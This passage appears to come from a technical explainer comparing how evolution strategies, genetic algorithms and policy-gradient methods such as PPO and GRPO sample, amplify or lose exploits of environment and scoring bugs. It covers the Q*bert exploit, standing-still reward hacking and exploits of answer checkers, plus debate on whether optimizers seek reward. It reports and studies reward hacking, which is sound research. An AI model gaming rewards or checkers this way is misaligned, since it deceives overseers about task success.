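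The chance of a long push also depends on how often the agent chooses an action. If it must push for 20 frames but chooses only every fourth frame, it needs just five unusual choices in a row, and the probability under action noise rises from about 10⁻²⁶ to about one in 3 million. Parameter noise gains much less, because a network whose parameters make it always push will keep pushing at any decision rate. In a related test on Pong, Salimans and colleagues trained ES with the agent choosing an action every one, two, three or four frames, and it learned about equally fast each time.

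### One unusual move, once

Action noise finds other bugs faster. Suppose the agent reaches a certain doorway in every episode, and a single unusual action there triggers the bug. If action noise selects that action with the same 5 percent probability, it triggers the bug about 40 times in 798 episodes. If one perturbation in 1,000 changes the preferred action at the doorway, ES triggers the bug about 0.8 times in the same amount of play.

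A perturbation might be more likely to change one choice than 20, which would narrow the gap. But parameter noise has another disadvantage here, because a change that makes the agent act differently at the doorway can also change how it plays on the way there. An agent with action noise can play normally, make one odd move, and return to normal play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, Salimans and colleagues found that random actions occasionally reach the first key, while a network with random parameters is very unlikely to. Getting the key requires several different moves in the right places, and a network that keeps repeating the same actions rarely produces them. The final scores are less clear evidence, because ES scored zero and the policy-gradient method A3C averaged 53 points, but A2C, a close relative of A3C, also scored zero.

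Parameter noise can also fail to produce varied behaviour. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. Such a network might find a bug that requires holding a button down, but it would miss almost any other. They fixed the problem with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of reference screens. This made the untrained network's choices more sensitive to small changes in the image. ES explores well only if changing the parameters changes the behaviour, which depends on how the network is built.

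### Unusual gaits in simulated robots

The best-known evidence that the two kinds of noise lead to different behaviour comes from a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. Salimans and colleagues report that ES learned a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backwards. They never observed these gaits with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the policy-gradient method that preceded PPO, and they take this as a sign that the two methods explore in qualitatively different ways.

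Such a claim depends on how many runs the researchers watched. A gait that appears in one training run in 20 would be absent from six runs about 74 percent of the time. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) describes a method that needed so little computation that the researchers could watch many more runs. They used a simplified ES to train linear policies, which compute each joint's action as a weighted sum of the robot's measurements, with no neural network. On a 48-processor machine, half of 100 humanoid runs reached the target score within 21 minutes, whereas they put TRPO's training time at about a day.

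Over those 100 runs, their humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards and move in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in the runs that trained most slowly, so the search seems to have got stuck on them rather than discovered better ways to move. Mania and colleagues also note that other researchers had already seen multiple humanoid gaits. The work they cite used a distributed version of PPO, so TRPO's narrow range does not seem to hold for policy gradients in general. None of these gaits requires a bug in the simulator, so they show variety of behaviour and are only indirect evidence about finding bugs.

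In the same experiments, random search found a form of reward hacking that suits a network without action noise. Some of the robots earn a bonus for every step on which they have not fallen, and on these it found policies that stood still. The humanoid's bonus is 5 points per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000 points. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training to get their robots to walk. They suspect that the designers added it to help policies with random actions, which keep the body in constant motion.

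### Parameter noise in gradient-trained agents

ES and TRPO differ in both the noise they use and how the agent learns from it. Plappert and colleagues separated these two differences by adding parameter noise, redrawn for each episode, to existing reinforcement learning methods. The agent still learned by gradient descent from its individual actions and rewards. They tested DQN, TRPO and DDPG, which trains one network to act and another to predict future reward. For DQN and DDPG, they adjusted the parameter noise so that it changed the agent's actions about as much as the action noise it replaced.

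One test used a chain of states that resembles a bug with a distant reward. The agent starts near the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001, and the far right end gives a reward of 1. DQN with ordinary random actions failed completely on moderately long chains, but DQN with parameter noise solved them. Plappert and colleagues warn that the task is unusually favourable to parameter noise, because the best strategy is always to go right. They expect parameter noise to work less well when different states require different actions.

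Results on the robot tasks with sparse rewards were mixed. DDPG learned to swing up a pole on a cart and to drive an underpowered car up a hill only with parameter noise. With the other kinds of noise, it never found a reward on either task. On a version of the running robot HalfCheetah that gives a reward only beyond a set distance, DDPG found the reward but never learned a successful policy. Every variant of DDPG failed on a task in which a swimming robot gathers targets. A double pendulum was easy enough to solve without noise.

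In the ordinary HalfCheetah task, agents with action noise, or with no noise, quickly settled into flipping onto their backs and wiggling forward. Agents with parameter noise began the same way but soon learned to run properly and earned much more reward. Parameter noise therefore does not always lead to odder final behaviour, because it can also help an agent escape an odd but mediocre habit.

Plappert and colleagues also compared their DQN agent with the published ES results on 21 Atari games. DQN with parameter noise scored higher on 15 of them after 40 million frames of play, compared with a billion for ES. It still failed on Montezuma's Revenge. A gradient-trained agent can therefore also use parameter noise to reach a bug that requires consistent behaviour. If such an agent found the blinking bug in Q\*bert, the cause might be the noise rather than the method that updated the network.

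### Episode length and network size

There are two theoretical arguments about when each kind of noise is more efficient. Salimans and colleagues compare the variance of the two gradient estimates. In REINFORCE, the gradient of the log-probability is a sum of *T* terms, one for each action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the episode's length. In ES, the gradient of the log-probability is a single term that does not depend on *T*. If the returns vary equally, the variance in REINFORCE is about 100 times higher for an episode of 25,000 actions than for one of 250, while the variance in ES is the same for both.

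Policy-gradient methods can reduce this disadvantage by discounting distant rewards or using a second network to predict future reward, both of which shorten the effective episode. Salimans and colleagues note that both techniques can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. Their argument concerns how noisy an update is once an episode has gone well, not how often an episode hits a bug.

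The size of the network works against ES. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs to reach a policy where the return is nearly flat, meaning that the squared length of its gradient is at most τ:

$$\text{parameter noise: } O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\tau^3}\right)\qquad\qquad\text{action noise: } O\!\left(\frac{p^2H^4}{\tau^4}\right)$$

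Here *d* is the number of parameters, *p* is the number of dimensions in an action and *H* is the number of decisions in an episode. Parameter noise becomes less efficient as the network grows, and action noise as episodes get longer. The bound for action noise does not depend on *d* because the policy-gradient update can calculate exactly how each parameter affects the chosen action.

Ignoring constants and τ, the two bounds are equal when *pH*² = *d*. For the Q\*bert network, with 1.7 million parameters and one choice at a time, they are equal at about 1,300 decisions per episode. Episodes in that experiment could last 25,000 decisions. The calculation is only suggestive, because both formulas are upper bounds and either method may do better than its bound.

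Vemula and colleagues tested this trade-off in both short and long episodes. In the shortest, an agent made a single decision: it saw an image of a handwritten digit, named the digit and earned 1 if it was right or −1 if it was wrong. With a network of 21,840 parameters, REINFORCE learned better than random search in parameter space. For longer episodes, they trained linear policies on two simulated robots and gave both approaches the same amount of interaction with the environment. Action noise did better when episodes were short, but parameter noise did much better as they grew longer, up to the 200 steps tested.

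These bounds provide little information about bugs that give no reward until the last step. The proofs assume that the return changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas such a bug adds its reward all at once. They also count training as successful when the return is locally flat, which can be true for a policy that plays well but has never encountered the bug. Vemula and colleagues make a more relevant point in passing, citing earlier theory that the chance of finding a rewarding sequence of actions can fall exponentially as the episode gets longer. The 20-step example shows this effect.

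### Language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that ES could train language models with billions of parameters using only 30 perturbed copies per update. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so all the exploration came from the parameters. Action noise had seemed likely to suit language models better because they have so many parameters. For a model with 3 billion parameters that writes answers of 1,000 tokens, the same rough calculation gives a bound for parameter noise about 9 million times larger than the bound for action noise.

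Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. ES scored highest on all seven. It raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10 percent to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the better of PPO and GRPO. The margin was much smaller on the smallest Llama model, at 16.8 percent against 14.5. The researchers used the same settings for every ES run but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain ES's advantage.

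The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a model is to search. Salimans and colleagues anticipated this in 2017 with a simple example. If a researcher copies every input to a linear model and gives the copies their own weights, the number of parameters doubles but the problem gets no harder. The difficulty depends on how many directions in parameter space affect the result. In a pretrained model, many perturbations may already lead to useful changes in behaviour.

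Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared the range of answers that models can still produce after ES and after GRPO. They measured Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of *K* sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, this follows the same formula as the chance of finding a bug in *N* episodes, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, with a correct answer in place of the bug and *K* in place of *N*. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on DeepScaleR, a harder set, using the same amount of computation for both methods. The table shows average scores in percent, over six benchmarks for the first three models and four mathematics benchmarks for the fourth.

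| Model | Pass@1: untrained / GRPO / ES | Pass@16: untrained / GRPO / ES | Pass@32: untrained / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 75.4 / 75.1 / 76.0 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 74.0 / 72.7 / 75.8 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 80.3 / 79.0 / 80.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 73.5 / 74.7 / 75.0 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

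"Untrained" here means before this round of training. GRPO did better than ES with one attempt, but ES did better with 16 or 32. For the three models trained on school mathematics, GRPO did worse than the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues cite concurrent work that found a similar pattern.

They link GRPO's losses to *entropy collapse*, in which a model concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer answers. When the answers a model already favours also earn above-average reward, each update makes them more likely and leaves less probability for the rest. While the smaller Qwen model was training on school mathematics, the spread of its token probabilities on a separate science test shrank substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES.

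The differences in coverage are modest. At 32 attempts, ES scored 0.9 to 3.4 points higher than GRPO, and the largest model scored only 0.1 points higher after ES than before training. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, the DeepSeek model scored 89.6 percent before training, 89.3 after ES and 89.0 after GRPO.

Broader coverage could help a model find bugs, because a model that still gives rare answers will occasionally give one that exploits a flaw in the scoring program. But Ba and colleagues counted correct answers from finished models, not exploits during training. Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking with ES, so greater variety does not necessarily produce more exploits.

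Ba and colleagues also prove that taking one answer from each of several copies in an ES population is at least as likely to include a correct one as taking the same number of answers from a single policy with the same average success rate. For example, if one of two copies always succeeds and the other never does, taking one answer from each guarantees a correct one, while taking two answers from a policy that succeeds half the time gives a 75 percent chance.

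This result holds for a particular set of copies, but ES draws its noise at random. If each copy plays one episode, the chance that at least one copy hits the bug depends only on the average hit rate over all possible perturbations, so variety by itself does not make ES better at finding bugs. Parameter noise finds a bug sooner than action noise only when it raises that average, as it does in the 20-step example.

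### How far the noise reaches

Parameter noise can change behaviour a lot, but it samples only networks whose parameters are close to the current ones. Suppose a network can reach a bug once its parameters move far enough in one particular direction. If the required distance is three times the noise scale σ, about one perturbation in 740 moves far enough, or roughly one per generation in a population of 798. At five times σ, only one in 3.5 million does, and the same population would need more than 4,000 generations on average to produce one.

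Increasing σ lets ES search further from the current parameters but damages more of what the network has already learned. Ba and colleagues found that too small a scale could leave ES trapped near a local optimum, while too large a scale could make training unstable or cause it to collapse. Action noise has a similar limit, because a policy that is nearly certain of its choices rarely tries anything else.

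The centre of the search also moves, so the search could reach a bug that was too far away at the start. Ba and colleagues found that ES moved language models about 41 to 44 times as far from their starting parameters as GRPO did. Most of the individual changes were small, and removing them barely affected performance on the training task. This suggests much of the movement was random drift in directions with little effect on the reward. Such drift is as likely to move a network away from a bug as towards one.

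Neither ES nor REINFORCE steers towards a reward that the agent has never received. If a bug pays only on its last step, an episode that stops one move short of it can have the same return as an episode that never came near it. Both methods then give the two episodes the same weight, so near misses do not make the next attempt more likely to succeed. ES got stuck in mediocre strategies on Seaquest and Enduro even with hundreds of copies per generation. Plappert and colleagues caution that parameter noise does not guarantee better exploration and needs to be tested case by case. To reward an agent for getting closer to an unknown bug, a researcher has to measure something besides the return, as novelty search does by rewarding unfamiliar behaviour.

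## How a sampled exploit spreads or is lost

When an agent first triggers a bug, it produces one unusually high return among many ordinary ones. The update rule then determines how often the exploit occurs in the next round. Update rules differ in whether the size of the reward matters and in how much of the exploiting behaviour they preserve.

### One lucky copy among 798

In the Q\*bert experiment, canonical ES moved the network towards the best 50 of its 798 noisy copies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues gave the copy in place *i* this weight:

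$$w_i=\frac{\log 50.5-\log i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\log 50.5-\log j)}$$

The best copy gets a weight of 3.92/47.6, or 8.2 percent. The second-best gets 6.8 percent, the tenth-best 3.4 percent and the fiftieth-best 0.02 percent.

Because only the ranking counts, the best copy gets 8.2 percent of the weight in the update whether it scores 20,000 or 1,000,000. The huge reward from the blinking exploit therefore influenced the network no more than the best ordinary game in a generation would have. The reward mainly made any copy that triggered the bug almost certain to rank high.

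The number of copies kept has a much larger effect on the pull. When 10 copies are kept as parents, the smallest number the team tried, the best copy gets 28 percent of the weight. With 400, the largest, it gets 1.5 percent. In OpenAI's version, the best copy gets about 0.5 percent of the weight that goes to above-average copies. The optimizer then rescales the step, however, so the percentages do not translate directly into distances moved.

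Even a small shift of the centre towards an exploit can make the exploit spread rapidly. In the earlier example, a network triggers the bug once its parameters lie at least three noise scales (3σ) from the current centre in one particular direction, and about one copy per generation does so. If one copy just reaches this threshold and ranks first, the centre moves 8.2 percent of the way towards it, or about 0.25σ. The threshold is then only 2.75σ from the new centre, and on average about 2.4 copies in the next generation trigger the bug.

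If two copies use the exploit and take the top two places, the distance from the centre to the threshold shrinks to about 2.3σ, and the expected number of exploiting copies rises to about 8. After another update, the expected number is about 75. Exploiting copies then fill all 50 parent places, and the following update moves the centre past the threshold. In four updates, the exploit has gone from appearing in one copy in 798 to being the network's normal behaviour.

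This example assumes that the bug rewards every copy past the threshold and that the same direction works each time. It also ignores the random push that the other 49 parents give the centre, which is about 0.17σ along that direction. Roughly one time in 13, this push completely cancels the pull from the lucky copy. A fragile exploit may also disappear because the update averages the parents and keeps none of them.

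### An exploit copied whole

A genetic algorithm can avoid this averaging. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) used a simple one to train Atari networks with more than 4 million parameters. In each generation of about 1,000 networks, the program chose parents at random from the highest scorers, added Gaussian noise to a copy of each parent's parameters and scored the results. It also copied the best network into the next generation unchanged, a practice called elitism, which preserved any exploit that network used, even a rare or delicate one.

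The best score in a generation may come from luck, so Such and colleagues tested each of the top 10 networks on 30 more episodes and kept the one with the highest average. This check would probably not have removed the blinking exploit. If a network has an 8 in 30 chance of triggering the bug in each episode, as in the Q\*bert tests, the chance that it never does so in 30 extra episodes is only about 1 in 11,000, and its average would far exceed that of any network playing normally.

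Elitism preserves the exploit, but the exploit spreads only if enough mutated children can still perform it. If 20 of 1,000 networks become parents, for example, each parent has about 50 children. When one child in 10 keeps the exploit, the first exploiting network leaves about five working copies in addition to itself, and networks with the exploit soon fill the parent places. When fewer than one child in 50 keeps it, each exploiting parent has fewer than one working child on average, and the exploit would die out without the unmodified copy that elitism preserves.

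Such and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games. The genetic algorithm, DQN and ES each had the best score on three games, and the policy-gradient method A3C had the best on four. The table shows two games on which the genetic algorithm did well and two on which it did badly. Higher scores are better, including in Skiing, where all scores are negative.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
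|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

These comparisons are rough. DQN used 200 million frames and the other methods used a billion, A3C's test episodes began from positions in human play, and the published scores for the three older methods had no error bars. Q\*bert was not among the games, and the paper reports no environment bugs. The results show that keeping good networks whole can work at this scale, although on the simulated humanoid the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and produced a slightly worse walk.

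Random search gives the clearest example of a single lucky sample worth keeping. It samples networks from the starting distribution and reports the best, with no learning between samples. In Frostbite, one network made 17 jumps across moving rows of ice to build an igloo, then went straight inside for a large reward. It scored 3,620, and its median score over 200 new starting conditions was 3,170. An algorithm that keeps its best candidate retains this whole sequence once it is sampled, whereas policy-gradient training would have to make each jump more likely.

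### One success in a group of answers

Plain REINFORCE scales each update by the *advantage*, which is the return minus the baseline. If an agent usually scores 6,500 on Q\*bert, a score of 1,000,000 pushes up the probabilities of the episode's actions about 74 times as hard as a score of 20,000, unless the program clips or rescales the rewards.

GRPO does rescale them: after subtracting the average reward of a group of *G* answers, it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one answer exploits a flaw in the scoring program and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 1/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*G* − 1)/*G*, so the exploiting answer's advantage is

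$$A=\frac{1-\frac{1}{G}}{\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

That is about 2.6 for a group of 8 and 5.4 for a group of 30. Each failed answer gets −1/√(*G* − 1), which is about −0.4 for the group of 8 and −0.2 for the group of 30.

The result would be the same if the exploit earned 1,000 points and the others earned nothing, because the standard deviation grows with the reward. For the same reason, one lucky copy among 100 got a weight of about 10 (√99 ≈ 9.95) in the ES example that used OpenAI's short program. How much a lone exploit earns matters in plain REINFORCE, but hardly at all in GRPO or in an ES that uses ranks.

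GRPO gives an exploit more weight when fewer answers in the group use it. If half the answers exploit the flaw, each of those answers has an advantage of only 1. If all or none do, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. An exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 per answer appears in about 0.8 percent of groups of 8.

*Clipping*, PPO's limit on how much an update can gain from changing the action probabilities, also weakens the effect of a single lucky episode. When an action has a positive advantage, its sample stops contributing to the update once the action's probability has grown by a set fraction, often 20 percent. GRPO usually uses the same rule. Updates for other samples can still push the probability further, but clipping means that an enormous advantage has little more effect than a large one.

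An exploit can still become common, because each increase in its probability makes it more likely to be sampled again. If a single action that triggers a bug starts with a probability of one in 100,000, and every update that includes it raises that probability by 20 percent, it needs about 60 such updates to reach 50 percent. With one opportunity per episode and 10,000 episodes per batch, only about one batch in 10 contains the action at first. Reaching 50 percent takes about 110 batches, more than half of which pass before the probability reaches one in 10,000.

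PPO clips each action separately, so long sequences of actions can gain more from each update. In the earlier example of 20 unusual moves in a row, raising the probability of each move by 20 percent makes the full sequence about 38 times as likely. But the agent has to complete the sequence once before this can happen, and a probability of 10⁻²⁶ is too low for that.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO when an automatic checker scores every answer 0 or 1. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success converges over rounds of training to a level above the success rate of the reference model, the fixed model to which GRPO ties the policy during training. Success here means passing the checker, so if a bug makes the checker give some wrong answers a 1, those exploits count as successes. The theorem guarantees a rise in passing answers overall,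 which could come from better solutions, exploits or both.

### Slow growth while the exploit is rare

A policy with two actions shows how an exploit's probability changes over time. Let *p* be the probability of the exploit and Δ the extra reward it earns over the ordinary action. The network gives each action a numerical preference, and the softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that gradient ascent on average reward changes each preference at a rate equal to the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

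For the two actions, the gap between the preferences therefore grows at a rate of 2Δ*p*(1 − *p*). A change in the gap alters the probability by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

While the probability *p* of sampling the exploit is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to *p*². One factor of *p* appears because the policy learns from the exploit only when it samples it, and the other because a given change in preference moves a small probability only slightly.

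Evolutionary theory has a similar equation. The *replicator equation* describes how the shares of competing strategies change in a population. According to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it corresponds to biological selection, comparing each strategy's fitness with the population's average. For two strategies it becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\Delta\,p(1-p)$$

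Here *p* is the share of the population that uses the exploit. Every individual that carries the exploit reproduces, so while the exploit is rare, its percentage growth rate stays close to Δ. Under the softmax policy gradient, the percentage growth rate is instead proportional to *p*.

The table shows how long an exploit takes to reach 50 percent when it earns 1 more than the ordinary action. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so 10 units would take 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. The last column is for rewards divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, assuming very large groups and a reward of 0 for the ordinary action.

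| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Policy gradient | Policy gradient, rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 | 32 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 50,011 | 316 |

Under the ordinary policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent takes about 500 of its 506 units to reach 10 percent. A researcher watching the average reward would see almost no change for most of training, then a sudden rise. Rescaling the rewards shortens this time, but less in practice than the last column suggests. With groups of 8, the time falls only from 506 units to about 190, because most groups contain no example of a rare exploit.

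The two rules are closely related mathematically. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that replacing ordinary gradient ascent with natural gradient ascent gives the replicator equation exactly. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same form of policy gradient for games in which an agent's reward depends on what other agents do, and also notes the resemblance.

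Hennes, Morrill and Omidshafiei (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, turned the connection into a training method with a one-line change that skips the gradient of the softmax, so the update no longer shrinks when an action is rare. On three small card games, including two simplified forms of poker, the method adapted quickly to changing conditions and significantly outperformed the standard policy gradient. Such a method should also amplify a rare exploit sooner, though Hennes and colleagues studied games between agents and did not look at environment bugs.

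A genetic algorithm follows the replicator equation only loosely. It selects by rank, so the size of an exploit's advantage doesn't affect its growth, and mutation breaks some of the copies. The most important similarity is that a rare exploit with a high rank reproduces at its full rate from the first generation.

With more than two actions, the policy gradient can make the best one less likely for a while. Suppose an exploit gets a reward of 1, a decent answer gets 0.5 and a poor answer gets 0. The exploit starts with a probability of 0.1 percent, and the other two split the rest equally. Under the gradient formula, the decent answer quickly displaces the poor one. By the time the decent answer reaches about 99 percent, the exploit has fallen to about 0.02 percent.

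The exploit loses ground because the preference for the decent answer grows quickly while the preference for the exploit barely changes. With exact averages, the exploit would eventually recover, but a real training run samples a finite number of answers and may stop long before then. Policy-gradient training can therefore lose an exploit it has already sampled by getting better at the intended task first. Under the replicator equation, the exploit would overtake the decent answer after about 12 units.

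The same slowness makes an established exploit hard to remove. If designers fix the bug partway through training, and the exploit then earns 1 less than ordinary play, a policy that uses it 99.9 percent of the time takes another 506 units to fall to 50 percent. In GRPO, more than 99 percent of groups of 8 would contain only the old exploit, and because all their answers would earn the same reward, those groups would produce no correction. A genetic algorithm drops a network in the next generation if it scores below its rivals, but by then most of the rivals may be descendants that use the same exploit.

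### Extreme solutions and the limits of sampling

Some writers on AI risk expect strong optimizers to usually find strange solutions, whatever the algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesizes in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in 2016, that for most goals people might try to give an advanced AI system, the highest-scoring outcome will lie at an extreme of the possible solutions and look weird to the people who set the goal. He adds that the problem is much less severe for less advanced systems.

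Yudkowsky's example is an AI told to make people smile. If the goal counts anything that resembles a smiling face, the AI can produce the most smiles by making the faces as small as possible, so it fills the universe with microscopic ones. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. The tic-tac-toe program that named squares enormously far away is a small, real example, because its score depended on winning and nothing limited the distance.

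Yudkowsky also argues that telling a system to settle for a good enough result is not enough. An AI that only has to fill a cauldron might flood the room to raise its confidence in success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Even an AI that stops at 99.9 percent could flood the room if a single stage of its decision process strongly optimizes something else. But knowing which outcome scores highest is not enough to tell whether a particular training method can reach it.

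In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that policy-gradient training does not tend to seek out the maximum reward. In his account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations but does not give the agent a goal of obtaining reward. He later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In model-free methods, the agent learns from experience without predicting the consequences of its actions in advance.

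Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the highest reward, but says the proofs assume far more exploration than real agents do. He compares the proofs to a learning rule that would send a person across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug they had never tried. People can avoid the drug because they do not sample every action. In the comments, Quintin Pope writes that if an agent never explores in some direction, training produces no gradient in that direction.

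This argument does not predict that policy-gradient training will avoid bugs. Turner considers an AI that accidentally presses its own reward button early in training, and accepts that the AI would become more likely to press the button again. He suggests keeping the button out of reach. For an environment bug, the equivalent is to prevent the policy from sampling the exploit even once, since the argument gives no reason to expect the policy to avoid the exploit after that.

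Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, also objected that a neural network can make an untried action more likely as a side effect of learning something similar, and that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to explore. Another commenter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argued that once a system understands the world well enough, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent would then favour systems that do this. Such a system might search for bugs deliberately, but there is no sign that the Q\*bert networks did.

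Another reply, associated with the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is that Turner's argument covers too narrow a class of methods. A planning system can look ahead and choose a rewarding action it has never taken. The standard example is tree search, which the Go program AlphaZero uses to simulate sequences of moves and compare the results. With enough search, its choices approach the best available under the rules. Turner answers that AlphaZero searches only part of the game and relies on a learned network to evaluate unfinished positions, so it may pursue whatever that network has learned to rate highly.

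The reply also says that a simple training method can produce a policy that does more than repeat rewarded actions. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to pull it and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right lever. A network with memory, trained by the same method on many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures, with no further training. Evolution could produce such a network, since it would outscore one whose behavior only selection can correct, but REINFORCE could produce one too.

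The update rules give little reason to exempt evolution from Turner's argument, because evolution, like policy-gradient training, selects from a sample. Neither ES nor REINFORCE gets a learning signal from a bug it has never triggered, and a genetic algorithm can copy only networks it has already generated. In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero unless another process, such as mutation, introduces it.

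Petroski Such and colleagues tested this directly in a maze that rewards a robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal. Following this reward leads the robot into dead ends. In 10 runs, the genetic algorithm got stuck in one of these traps and did not solve the maze. Evolution strategies did even worse, and DQN and A2C, a policy-gradient method, also failed, even though the highest reward was at the goal. A version of the genetic algorithm that ignored reward and looked for unfamiliar behaviour did reach the goal.

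In principle, evolutionary search and policy-gradient training would both find every bug with unlimited sampling. Gaussian noise can produce any set of parameters, and a softmax policy gives every action some probability. The exact policy gradient therefore includes a pull towards even the rarest exploit, but that pull can be too weak to matter in practice. In the two-action equation, an exploit that starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ takes about 5 × 10²⁵ units of time to reach 50 percent.

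Planning is more of an exception, but only if the planner's simulation contains the bug. A tree search that runs copies of the actual Atari emulator could trigger the blinking bug in a simulated future and then choose actions that lead to it. A planner that learned its own model of Q\*bert from ordinary play would almost certainly not predict the bug, because ordinary games would not reveal the suspected memory error.

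Both families can still include the single stage of strong optimization that Yudkowsky warns about. Elitism picks the highest-scoring network out of about 1,000 in every generation. Policy-gradient updates are more gradual, but researchers often save many versions of a network and keep the one with the best test score, as the QR-DQN team did for its reported Q\*bert result. If one saved version exploits a bug, selecting by score can preserve the exploit even when further training would have removed it.

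## Fragile exploits and what averaging does to them

An exploit spreads only if it keeps earning reward when conditions change. The next noisy copy has slightly different parameters, the next episode draws different actions, and the game may start from a different position. Each training method scores a behaviour by its average return over some of these changes, so an exploit that fails under them scores much lower. The methods average over different changes, and an exploit can work under one kind and fail under another.

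### What each method averages over

An evolution strategy (ES) averages over nearby parameters. If the return *F* changes smoothly and the noise scale σ is small, a second-order expansion gives the average as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]\approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

The sum is the total curvature over all *d* parameters. Curvature is negative at the top of a peak, so the average lies below the peak, and the gap grows as the peak gets sharper.

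For a narrow exploit the loss can be severe. Suppose that its extra reward falls off along a bell curve of width *w* as the parameters move away from the ideal setting, and that this happens in *k* independent directions. Averaged over the noise, the share of the extra reward that remains is

$$\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{k/2}$$

When *w* is twice the noise scale, an exploit that is narrow in one direction keeps 89 percent of its extra reward. One narrow in 10 directions keeps 33 percent, and one narrow in 100 keeps about one part in 70,000.

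Policy-gradient training averages over sampled actions. If an exploit needs *k* particular actions and the policy picks each with probability *p*, the exploit works with probability *p*^*k*. But training can raise *p*, and at 99.9 percent per action, even a 20-action exploit works 98 percent of the time. As the policy becomes more certain, training averages over less variation, unless it also rewards the policy for staying random.

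In a simple ES the noise scale σ is fixed, so the test does not relax in this way. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first included a standard procedure for adapting σ during training, but removed it because it barely changed σ in the few thousand updates they had time for. The network can still become less sensitive to the noise, for instance by growing its weights so that a fixed perturbation has less effect.

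A genetic algorithm that scores each candidate on one episode does the least averaging. Suppose 100 networks in a population carry an exploit that works from only 1 percent of starting positions. In any generation, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them starts from one of those positions, and a single success can put that network at the top of the ranking. Evaluating the network's mutated children tests the exploit again, but elitism keeps the original network even if they don't inherit the exploit.

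Randomness in the environment affects both evolutionary search and policy-gradient training, since neither can remove it through training. The more episodes each candidate or policy plays, the more of this randomness the method averages over.

### Does parameter noise produce robust networks?

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether averaging over parameters makes a practical difference. A finite-difference method nudges the parameters slightly to estimate the slope at a single point. ES uses random nudges and behaves similarly when they are small, but with larger noise it climbs the average return of a whole neighbourhood. In one example, a two-parameter landscape has a path that narrows as it climbs. ES stops partway along, where too many of its copies would fall off the sides, while a finite-difference method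 can continue.

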